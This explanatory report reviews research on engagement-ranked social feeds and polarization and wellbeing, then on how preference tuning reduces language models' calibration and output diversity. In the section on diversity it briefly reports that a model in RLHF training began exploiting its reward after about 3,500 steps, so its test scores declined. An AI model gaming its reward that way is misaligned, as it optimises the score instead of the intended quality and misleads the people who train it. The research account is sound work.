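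The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The election changed what people were posting, so this growth doesn't show what happens as optimization gets stronger. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

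The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as a registered report, a format in which referees judge the plan before the researchers collect the data. One referee warned that the planned sample of 1,600 could not detect effects on attitudes as small as those in earlier field experiments. The final sample was larger, but with about 670 people per feed, the study could still have missed small effects on attitudes or behavior. Another referee thought that measuring what the feeds showed was closer to a check that the intervention had worked than to a finding. But that measurement is the central result for how engagement ranking affects omitted qualities, because the team controlled the objective and assigned it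 at random.

A different experiment tested whether hostile posts affect readers for more than a minute after reading. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension and a language model to reorder posts on X during the 2024 campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the tool deleted nothing. After ten days, the change in feelings toward the other party was about 2 points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

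*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other one has widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The two-point effect of ten days of reordering is therefore equivalent to about three and a half years of the national trend. This comparison does not show that the effect would last that long, or that it would double after twenty days.

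Stray and colleagues ran a six-month experiment that randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. The alternatives raised or added posts that appeal across party lines, challenge political stereotypes or come from credible news outlets, and one also pushed toxic posts down. Together they narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points. That is no larger than the effect in the ten-day experiment, although the two experiments changed different things. Stray and colleagues could alter only what people saw in a desktop browser, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

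Under the alternatives, active use in the browser rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. X could apparently have made its feed slightly less divisive without reducing time spent, which suggests that some of the divisiveness did not increase engagement. Milli and colleagues report a similar result from the Piccardi experiment, in which ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

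### Is a chronological feed a fair baseline?

Several of these findings depend on a comparison with a chronological feed. That comparison is reasonable in one respect, because people could have used a chronological feed instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in the preprint of their audit that Twitter let users switch to it. In a 2023 experiment on X, about a quarter of participants had already switched.

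That experiment also shows the main weakness of the chronological feed as a baseline, which is that past use of the ranked feed can change what it contains. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and followed more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one mostly kept following the accounts they had picked up.

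So the ranking algorithm has already partly shaped a long-time user's chronological feed. If the algorithm steers people toward following angry accounts, comparing the two feeds understates its effect. Writers may also learn which posts spread and write more of them. That would make both feeds angrier, and the comparison would miss this part of the damage completely.

Chronological feeds have other biases. The ten newest posts favor accounts that post all day. In the audit data, Efstratiou and colleagues found that the chronological feed sorted people by party more than the ranked one did. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that news organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked feed, which had more entertainment and more political activists. People who want less politics and people who want more journalism will disagree about which feed is better. A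 chronological feed can serve as the comparison for a claim of degradation because it shows what happens without engagement ranking, but it is a poor ideal. The diversified Bluesky feed and the five alternatives in Stray and colleagues' experiment are better guides to what a platform could do instead.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, as in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. But switching the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues, including the war in Ukraine, about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The Piccardi experiment did change feelings about the opposing party, perhaps because it altered hostile posts specifically, whereas X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once.

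### Stated preference and welfare

The audit and the study of values both measure the feed against what people say they want, and both find that it falls short. Economists usually trust choices more than statements, because survey answers may not predict behavior and people sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants. On that view, if someone says they hate political arguments but spends an hour in one, the hour shows what they want.

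A reply to an infuriating post is poor evidence that someone wanted to see it, and people can also regret their choices. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But the ones based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off, with their time better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Because enjoyment also matters, this doesn't settle which preferences a feed should serve, but it does show that clicks leave out something people care about on reflection.

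Ranking by stated preferences has problems too. Milli and colleagues' alternative feed, for example, showed people fewer posts from their political opponents. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people weight the values they want in their feed. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could use the controls to build feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement feed. It is unknown whether those people would be happier after a month. Epstein, whose team found the mismatch on X, told 404 Media that feeds built only from a person's own values could become echo chambers, which he called "very scary and dark".

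More direct measures of welfare show very little harm. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, seven weeks of X's ranked feed had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing after six months of alternative rankings. Their participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, the opposite of what the Bluesky users said about the diversified feed. The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier and more hostile political posts is much stronger than the evidence that it makes readers unhappier.

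## Facebook and Instagram: political attitudes and wellbeing

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram and survey them about politics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the part of this project most relevant to feed ranking. From September 24 to December 23, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users had either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. The team predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarized (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). It also expected them to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics.

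People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, shared and commented less. The usual ranking was therefore holding attention as intended. Some of the lost time went to other apps. Iyer reports that TikTok use rose by 36% and YouTube use by 20%, which is about 1.4 and 3.7 extra minutes a day.

The ranking algorithms had mixed effects on omitted qualities. On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. Each type of content made up only about 3% of the algorithmic feed, so these are changes of one or two posts in every hundred.

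Guess and colleagues found that none of this significantly changed how people felt about the other party, how far apart they stood on issues, or what they knew about the election. They also found no significant difference in turnout or other political activity.

One companion experiment removed every reshared post from users' Facebook feeds. Another, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, covered 23,377 users and pushed down posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics.

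| Change to the feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from the other side | Untrustworthy sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | 53.7% → 48.1% | 20.7% → 18.7% | Up by more than two-thirds |
| No reshared posts | 53.7% → 51.1% | 20.7% → 19.7% | Down |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | Down by about a third | Up | Down |

Neither companion experiment found a significant effect on polarization. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that staying off Facebook or Instagram for the final six weeks before the vote had little or no effect on people's political views, their opinion of the opposing party or their belief in claims of election fraud. If six weeks off the platforms barely changed these attitudes, three months with a reordered feed was unlikely to change them much.

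### How much the null result rules out

A result of "no significant change" means that any effect was too small for the experiment to detect. Here the threshold was about 0.03 standard deviations for feelings about the parties, which is very sensitive by the standards of social science. But polarization changes slowly. Americans' feelings about the two parties drifted apart by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, or less than 0.03 a year. Even if social feeds caused all of that drift, which nobody has shown, three months' worth would be about 0.007 standard deviations, and the experiment would have missed it.

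Polarization was rising long before Facebook existed, so feeds cannot be the whole cause. Attitudes can shift quickly when an experiment targets them directly, as in the ten-day test on X that moved hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds. The Facebook result is good evidence against large, fast effects of the ordinary ranking on an individual, but it provides little evidence about small effects that build up over ten years.

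Using a chronological feed as the comparison raises a different problem. The feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and if both affect attitudes, their effects could have cancelled out. Guess and colleagues accept that another ranking system might have given different results. The experiment on like-minded sources partly answers this objection, because it reduced both incivility and misinformation and there was still no effect on attitudes.

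A harder objection is that everyone else stayed on the algorithmic feed. Participants' friends still read and shared what the algorithm showed them, so some posts it selected reached the chronological group. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people write, a gap that also weakens chronological baselines on X. A larger sample would not help, because only an experiment that switches whole communities to the new feed could measure this effect.

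Outsiders also questioned the project's independence. Meta employees worked on the studies, and the company influenced the research questions and methods but could not block results. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who monitored the collaboration, as saying that Meta "set the agenda". Wagner still judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

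The most serious dispute concerns the control group. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, intended to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The published study did not mention them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers might attribute the results to Facebook's usual algorithm when the algorithm had been temporarily changed.

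They used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users viewed news articles from more than a thousand outlets, and sorted the outlets by an independent rating of factual accuracy. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

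With the chronological feed's untrustworthy share set at 100, the algorithmic feed scores 59, a gap of 41%. By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, the everyday algorithm would have scored about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), a gap of 22%. But the drop in untrustworthy views began on election day, after 40 of the experiment's 91 days. Correcting only the later days gives a score of about 68 and a gap of 32%.

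On these figures, the algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than date order did, but its advantage was a quarter to a half smaller. The correction could be too large or too small, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthiness differently from the experiment, nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect, and a surge of election rumors may have hidden part of the changes' impact.

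*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed this criticism as a letter in September 2024. It said in an accompanying editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The criticism is weaker against the finding on polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes and suggest only that other results correlated with exposure to untrustworthy sources might also change.

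Meta apparently made its feed less misleading within weeks by adding ranking rules, and later withdrew them. Bagchi and colleagues cite the journalist Jeff Horwitz, who reports that some employees believed the company withdrew them to protect growth. If so, the company knowingly gave up an omitted quality for its objective. But the evidence for this motive is employees' accounts, and emergency rules can have other drawbacks, such as burying accurate posts.

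### Paying people to log off

The best experiments on wellbeing pay people to stop using the product. In the largest early one, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two co-authors offered Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed.

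The 2020 election project ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that everyone deactivated and felt part of the same kind of study. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into one index.

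Leaving Facebook raised the index by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram raised it by 0.041, but this increase was not significant by the team's own threshold after they adjusted for the 61 outcomes tested across the project.

Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had roughly a fifth of that effect.

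An average effect can hide greater harm to one group. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram raised the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Leaving Facebook raised it more among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons, and the differences between groups were at the edge of statistical significance, so they are better treated as hypotheses for another trial to test. The result for young women does fit a concern raised before the study.

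Smaller trials have found bigger benefits. Allcott and colleagues identified seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in a study of 151 people to 0.47 in a study of 140, with a precision-weighted average of 0.11. The small studies are very imprecise, and only two of the seven had published an analysis plan in advance. Such studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking, which may explain part of the gap.

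The sample also limits the results, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week may differ from those who are not. Participants also knew whether they had left, so some may have reported the improvement they expected to feel.

Still, these trials are much better evidence than the hundreds of studies that compare heavy and light users. Allcott and colleagues tried such comparisons on their own data, and also followed the same individuals over time. Both methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the opposite sign from the experimental result. Unhappy people may turn to social media or withdraw from it, and it is hard to distinguish either pattern from an effect of the app using survey data.

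### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook's early history offers a way to study what happens when a whole community joins, which an experiment that pays scattered individuals to leave can't show. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college. Only students with an email address from a college with access could join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile.

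Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook arrived at 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health between 2000 and 2008. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access did not change. For example, if the share of depressed students rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at a college still waiting for it, the estimated effect is an increase of two percentage points.

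The arrival of Facebook worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues translate this into a two-percentage-point increase in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect on the index is about 22% of the effect that earlier research attributes to losing a job. Students also reported more often that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

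The comparison is fair only if the colleges would have followed parallel paths without Facebook. They may not have, because Facebook went first to selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. A constant difference between colleges would not bias the result, because the method compares only changes, but a difference in trends would. Braghieri and colleagues checked whether the colleges were already diverging before Facebook arrived, allowed for separate trends, and compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time. The last check does not depend on parallel paths between colleges. The survey recorded which college a student attended but not whether the student used Facebook, a weakness they could not remove.

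The harm grew the longer students had access to Facebook, over the two and a half years that the data could cover. It was also greater for students likely to compare themselves unfavorably with others, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook probably caused the harm by encouraging such comparisons.

Engagement ranking had little to do with the decline in students' wellbeing after Facebook reached their colleges, because the site then had profiles and friends but no feed of content (*thefacebook and mental health trends*, 2023). A social network can evidently make students feel worse without an algorithm deciding what they see. Ranking might make students' comparisons with one another more frequent or more painful, but this study can't show whether it does.

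### What Meta's own research found

Meta has far more data on its users' wellbeing than any outside team, but most of what the public knows of its internal research came from leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked slides on Instagram and teenagers. In one, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This finding is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of causation because the survey asked girls to diagnose the source of their feelings and had no comparison group.

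In November 2025, Reuters reported on newly public court filings by US school districts suing Meta. The filings cite documents on a 2020 project called Mercury, which was closer to an experiment. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study people who deactivated Facebook. According to the filings, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta ended the work without publishing it. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed.

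The filings are one side's account in a lawsuit. Mercury's result points in the same direction as the published trials, and the reporting gives no effect size, so it adds little to what is known about the size of the harm. It matters more for judging the public record, which would understate harm if companies routinely shelved unwelcome results. The published 2020 trials were protected against this because the academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

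### Why deactivation does not measure ranking

All of these studies measure the effect of having or losing the whole product. Someone who deactivates Facebook gives up the ranked feed, but also friends' birthdays, local groups, the ads and the habit of checking the phone. The studies find a shortfall compared with life without the app, which isn't necessarily a degradation caused by ranking.

Leaving Facebook could improve wellbeing by the same amount for very different reasons. Suppose that contact with friends on Facebook improves wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations and that engagement ranking reduces it by 0.11. Leaving would then bring a gain of 0.06. The gain would also be 0.06 if ranking did no harm and the whole loss came from comparing oneself with others. A better ranking rule could make Facebook good for its users in the first case but would change nothing in the second.

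Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use and found that participants spent about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compares Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also select what to show. If ranking harms people on all of these services in the same way, deactivating one of them would not reveal the harm.

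The trials also don't show how effects change as optimization gets stronger. The closest available measure is how much people used the platform before the study, since heavier users give up more when they leave. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between heavy and light users. That counts somewhat against a harm that grows steadily with use, but hours on an app don't measure how strongly its ranking is optimized for engagement.

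A better experiment would leave everyone's account open and randomly vary the ranking rule. It would need at least three groups to show the shape of the effect, for example with the weight on predicted engagement halved, unchanged and doubled. Friends, ads and features would stay the same, and researchers would survey participants' wellbeing for at least a year, including those who had stopped using the app. To capture changes in what people write, the experiment would have to assign ranking rules to whole colleges or towns, so that friends mostly shared the same rule.

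It would also have to be large. For a standard test comparing two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

If ranking accounts for half of the 0.060 effect of Facebook, the experiment must detect an effect of 0.03, which takes about 18,000 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. Assigning whole towns raises these figures, because people in the same town resemble one another. Meta could recruit that many people, since its invitations to the 2020 Facebook deactivation study drew more than 670,000 clicks. The company would also have to log and disclose every other change to the ranking during the experiment, because new emergency measures could again alter the control group.

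## Calibration and diversity in preference-tuned language models

Preference tuning allows comparisons that are rare in research on social feeds. Nobody outside Meta can change its ranking rule, but anyone with enough computing power can train copies of an openly released language model on different objectives and compare them. The objective in preference tuning is a score for how much people like an answer. It leaves out calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and output diversity, which is how much its answers to the same or similar prompts vary.

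### Measuring calibration and diversity

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it picks. The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

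Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is 90% confident and gets 35 right, or 70%. On the other 50 it is 60% confident and gets 30 right, or 60%. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the measured calibration error depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. A model can also reach zero error without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the example, which got 65 of 100 questions right, would do so by claiming 65% confidence every time. Models also express confidence in words, and a model with reliable probabilities may still word its answers too confidently.

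Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. In bits, it is

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each answer. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

### Why preference tuning narrows answers

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution:

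tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, has the same solution.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with 60% probability and answer B with 40%, and A's reward is higher by ln 1.5. Under the usual assumption about reward scores, this gap means that 60% of people prefer A, so the starting model already matches people's preferences. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β).

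| | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 60% | 0.97 |
| β = 1 | 2.25 | 69% | 0.89 |
| β = 0.1 | 86 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| β = 0.01 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At those values, a mild majority preference can become a near-certainty in the model's output. If 55% of people prefer one of two synonyms that were equally likely before tuning, a model tuned with β = 0.1 uses the preferred one about 88% of the time.

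The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. If rewards follow those shares and the starting model gives the four answers equal probability, a model tuned with β = 0.1 recommends a higher minimum wage more than 99.9% of the time.

The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion, and a run that stops early will not reach that result. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that raising β as a remedy has a drawback, because it also keeps the model closer to a starting point that people like less.

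The same sharpening harms calibration, because preference tuning moves probability towards the higher-scoring answer whether or not the model has good grounds for it. A base model is trained only to predict text, so if its 70%-confident answers are right only 60% of the time, it can reduce its prediction error by lowering its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining probably makes such easy improvements, and that rewarding preferred answers gives no similar incentive.

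### Measurements of calibration

Evidence of this problem dates from the early chatbots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), tuning improved the model's factuality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report's calibration results after training on human feedback as evidence that such training damages calibration even when accuracy rises.

Nakkiran and colleagues have since tested this more widely, in over 650 evaluations of models from four families. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

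These comparisons cover models that differ in more than their reward. A stricter comparison used versions of a single model, Mistral-7B, from different stages of training. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, were both better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO. But preference tuning is only one source of miscalibration. Base models were underconfident on grade-school math problems when they reasoned step by step, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

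Supervised training can also repair the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning brought ECE to 0.034, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.135 and DPO gave a similar result to reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this is better evidence that supervised training repairs overconfidence than that reinforcement learning causes it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found much the same. Reinforcement learning made models about 3% more accurate than supervised training did, but left their overconfidence almost unchanged. In this report's terms, the second result is a shortfall that reinforcement learning failed to fix, not a degradation.

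*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised training can also significantly worsen calibration, especially on questions unlike the training data. Label smoothing, a standard adjustment that trains the model toward slightly less than complete certainty, reduced the calibration error for every model and dataset with little loss of accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident wrong answers at successive training stages of one model. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference tuning, raised them from 63 to 258, or from 0.28% to 1.16% of cases. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning added more, and the model's probabilities became sharper at every stage.

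Users of the newest commercial models cannot check how well this applies to those models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports give scores on dozens of tests, but none includes calibration results.

### Measurements of diversity

An early study by Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models tuned on human feedback with models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The models tuned on feedback coped better with unfamiliar inputs, especially those further from the training data, but their outputs were much less varied. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that study and also reports a loss of variety during training. When the researchers tuned models of about 25 billion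 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance, the entropy of the models' answers fell continuously. In one run, test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then declined because the model had begun to exploit its reward.

Diversity declined steadily while overall performance first rose and then fell, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would still have lost some diversity. The size of the loss depended on the training recipe. When Shen and colleagues trained on prompts that were harder to exploit, and put math and coding first, answers to creative tasks kept more of their entropy and answers to reasoning tasks ended up with less. The new recipe also scored higher overall, so in this case keeping creative answers more varied did not require giving up quality.

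Comparisons of finished models show similar results. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 study that estimated that base models have about 12 plausible next steps at each point in their text, while tuned models have about 1.2. It also cites West and Potts (2025), who found that base models beat their tuned versions at generating random numbers and at games that require unpredictability. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that base models also did better at creative writing.

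The evidence on range of opinion is thinner. The minimum-wage example is a theoretical argument based on the formula. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that models tuned on human feedback with the usual KL penalty could express only a limited range of political views.

Finished models can be extremely repetitive. Lanchantin and colleagues asked GPT-4o 10,000 times to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. By their percentages, it produced about 255 different names, 74 cities and 38 occupations. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that on a word-association test of creativity, six models' ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5% of their output. Both results show a shortfall in diversity, but they can't show that tuning caused it because neither compares a model with its own base version.

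### How much of the sameness comes from the reward

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, doubt that preference tuning is the main cause of similar answers. They took four open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage, asked each copy 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. After supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used, average similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions, on a scale where 1 means identical. DPO and the reinforcement learning after it raised similarity only modestly.

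They then looked for the same pattern in base models and found that prompting a model to sound like an assistant was enough to bring out the clichés. Without such a prompt, a base version of Llama 3.1 completed a metaphor about time with things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prefix, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors.

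Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could implant a new favorite metaphor. They trained a model on about a thousand examples, including a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, but the model went on calling time a river. The model adopted an odd metaphor only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, whereas a single copy was enough to reinforce a common one. The researchers conclude that models learn their favorites in pretraining, and that later stages reveal and amplify them.

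The fine-tuning and base-model tests cover only metaphors on five topics, and the fine-tuning used one small model. *Narrative Flattening* cites a 2026 study of fiction by Hamilton and Mimno that reached a different conclusion, tracing the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Both findings can be right, because the formula multiplies the starting probability by a reward term. A cliché that is already common in the base model starts with a higher probability, and a reward that also favors it raises that probability further. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that for open questions much of the loss has happened by the time preference tuning begins. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore overstates the effect of the preference reward.

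However, supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the human writing they are meant to match and others less, and that further fine-tuning moved both closer to the human level of variety. It also found that human annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A better reward model may therefore not prevent the loss of variety, since even one that reproduced the annotators' judgments perfectly would still push models towards conventional answers.

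### Putting the omitted quality into the objective

Two methods show how far developers can avoid the loss if they try. Slocum and colleagues noticed that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model near its starting point, and it also keeps the answers spread out. Their soft preference learning gives each job its own weight, β for staying close and α for entropy, and the solution becomes

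tuned probability ∝ starting probability^(β/α) × exp(reward ÷ α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. In the worked example with β = 0.1, raising α to 0.2 lowers the probability of answer A from 98.9% to 90%. Raising α to 1 lowers it to 61%, close to the 60% of people who prefer A.

Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on versions of Mistral-7B. They compared it with the usual way of getting more varied answers, raising the temperature, which makes each token choice more random. Soft preference learning gave the better trade-off on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it beat more refined sampling methods on six of them. Quality eventually fell as α rose, but the text stayed readable at settings where high temperature produced mostly nonsense.

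Restoring calibration required less of a trade-off. On two multiple-choice tests, ordinary DPO left the model worse calibrated than it had been before preference tuning. With α slightly above β, the tuned model was better calibrated and more accurate than the DPO version, and higher settings made it better calibrated than the starting model. At least for this model and these tests, overconfidence did not improve accuracy.

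Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO formula but changed the training examples. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) trains it to prefer the most unusual of the answers that score well enough over the most commonplace of the poor ones. One of their tests used the invented-person task and started from a small Llama model that had already been preference-tuned. The reward checked only whether the output had the required format. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for 10,000 attempts.

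| Model | Valid outputs | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4,551 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 |
| DPO | 9,999 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 |
| DivPO | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 |

Lanchantin and colleagues measure diversity as the share of valid outputs that are unique. On average it fell from 24% to 8.5% under DPO and rose to 54% under DivPO. Variety did fall under DPO, which produced fewer distinct people from more than twice as many valid outputs. But the percentages exaggerate the fall, because repeats become more common as a list gets longer.

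The formula doesn't predict this loss of diversity, because every valid output earned the same reward and the formula leaves answers with equal rewards in their original proportions. Some of the loss must come from how training works in practice. Lanchantin and colleagues point to one likely cause, which is that this version of DPO trains the model on its own fresh output, so its training data narrows as its answers do. When they ran DPO on a fixed set of examples instead, diversity fell only to 20%.

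The format reward made variety easy to add, since an unusual name is as valid as a common one. Stories are a harder test, because an unusual choice may be worse. Lanchantin and colleagues had each tuned model suggest keywords for a title, then had the starting model turn the keywords into 16 short stories. The percentage for DivPO is how far below the best answer's score an answer can fall and still count as good enough, as a share of the score range.

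| Source of keywords | Different words across the 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

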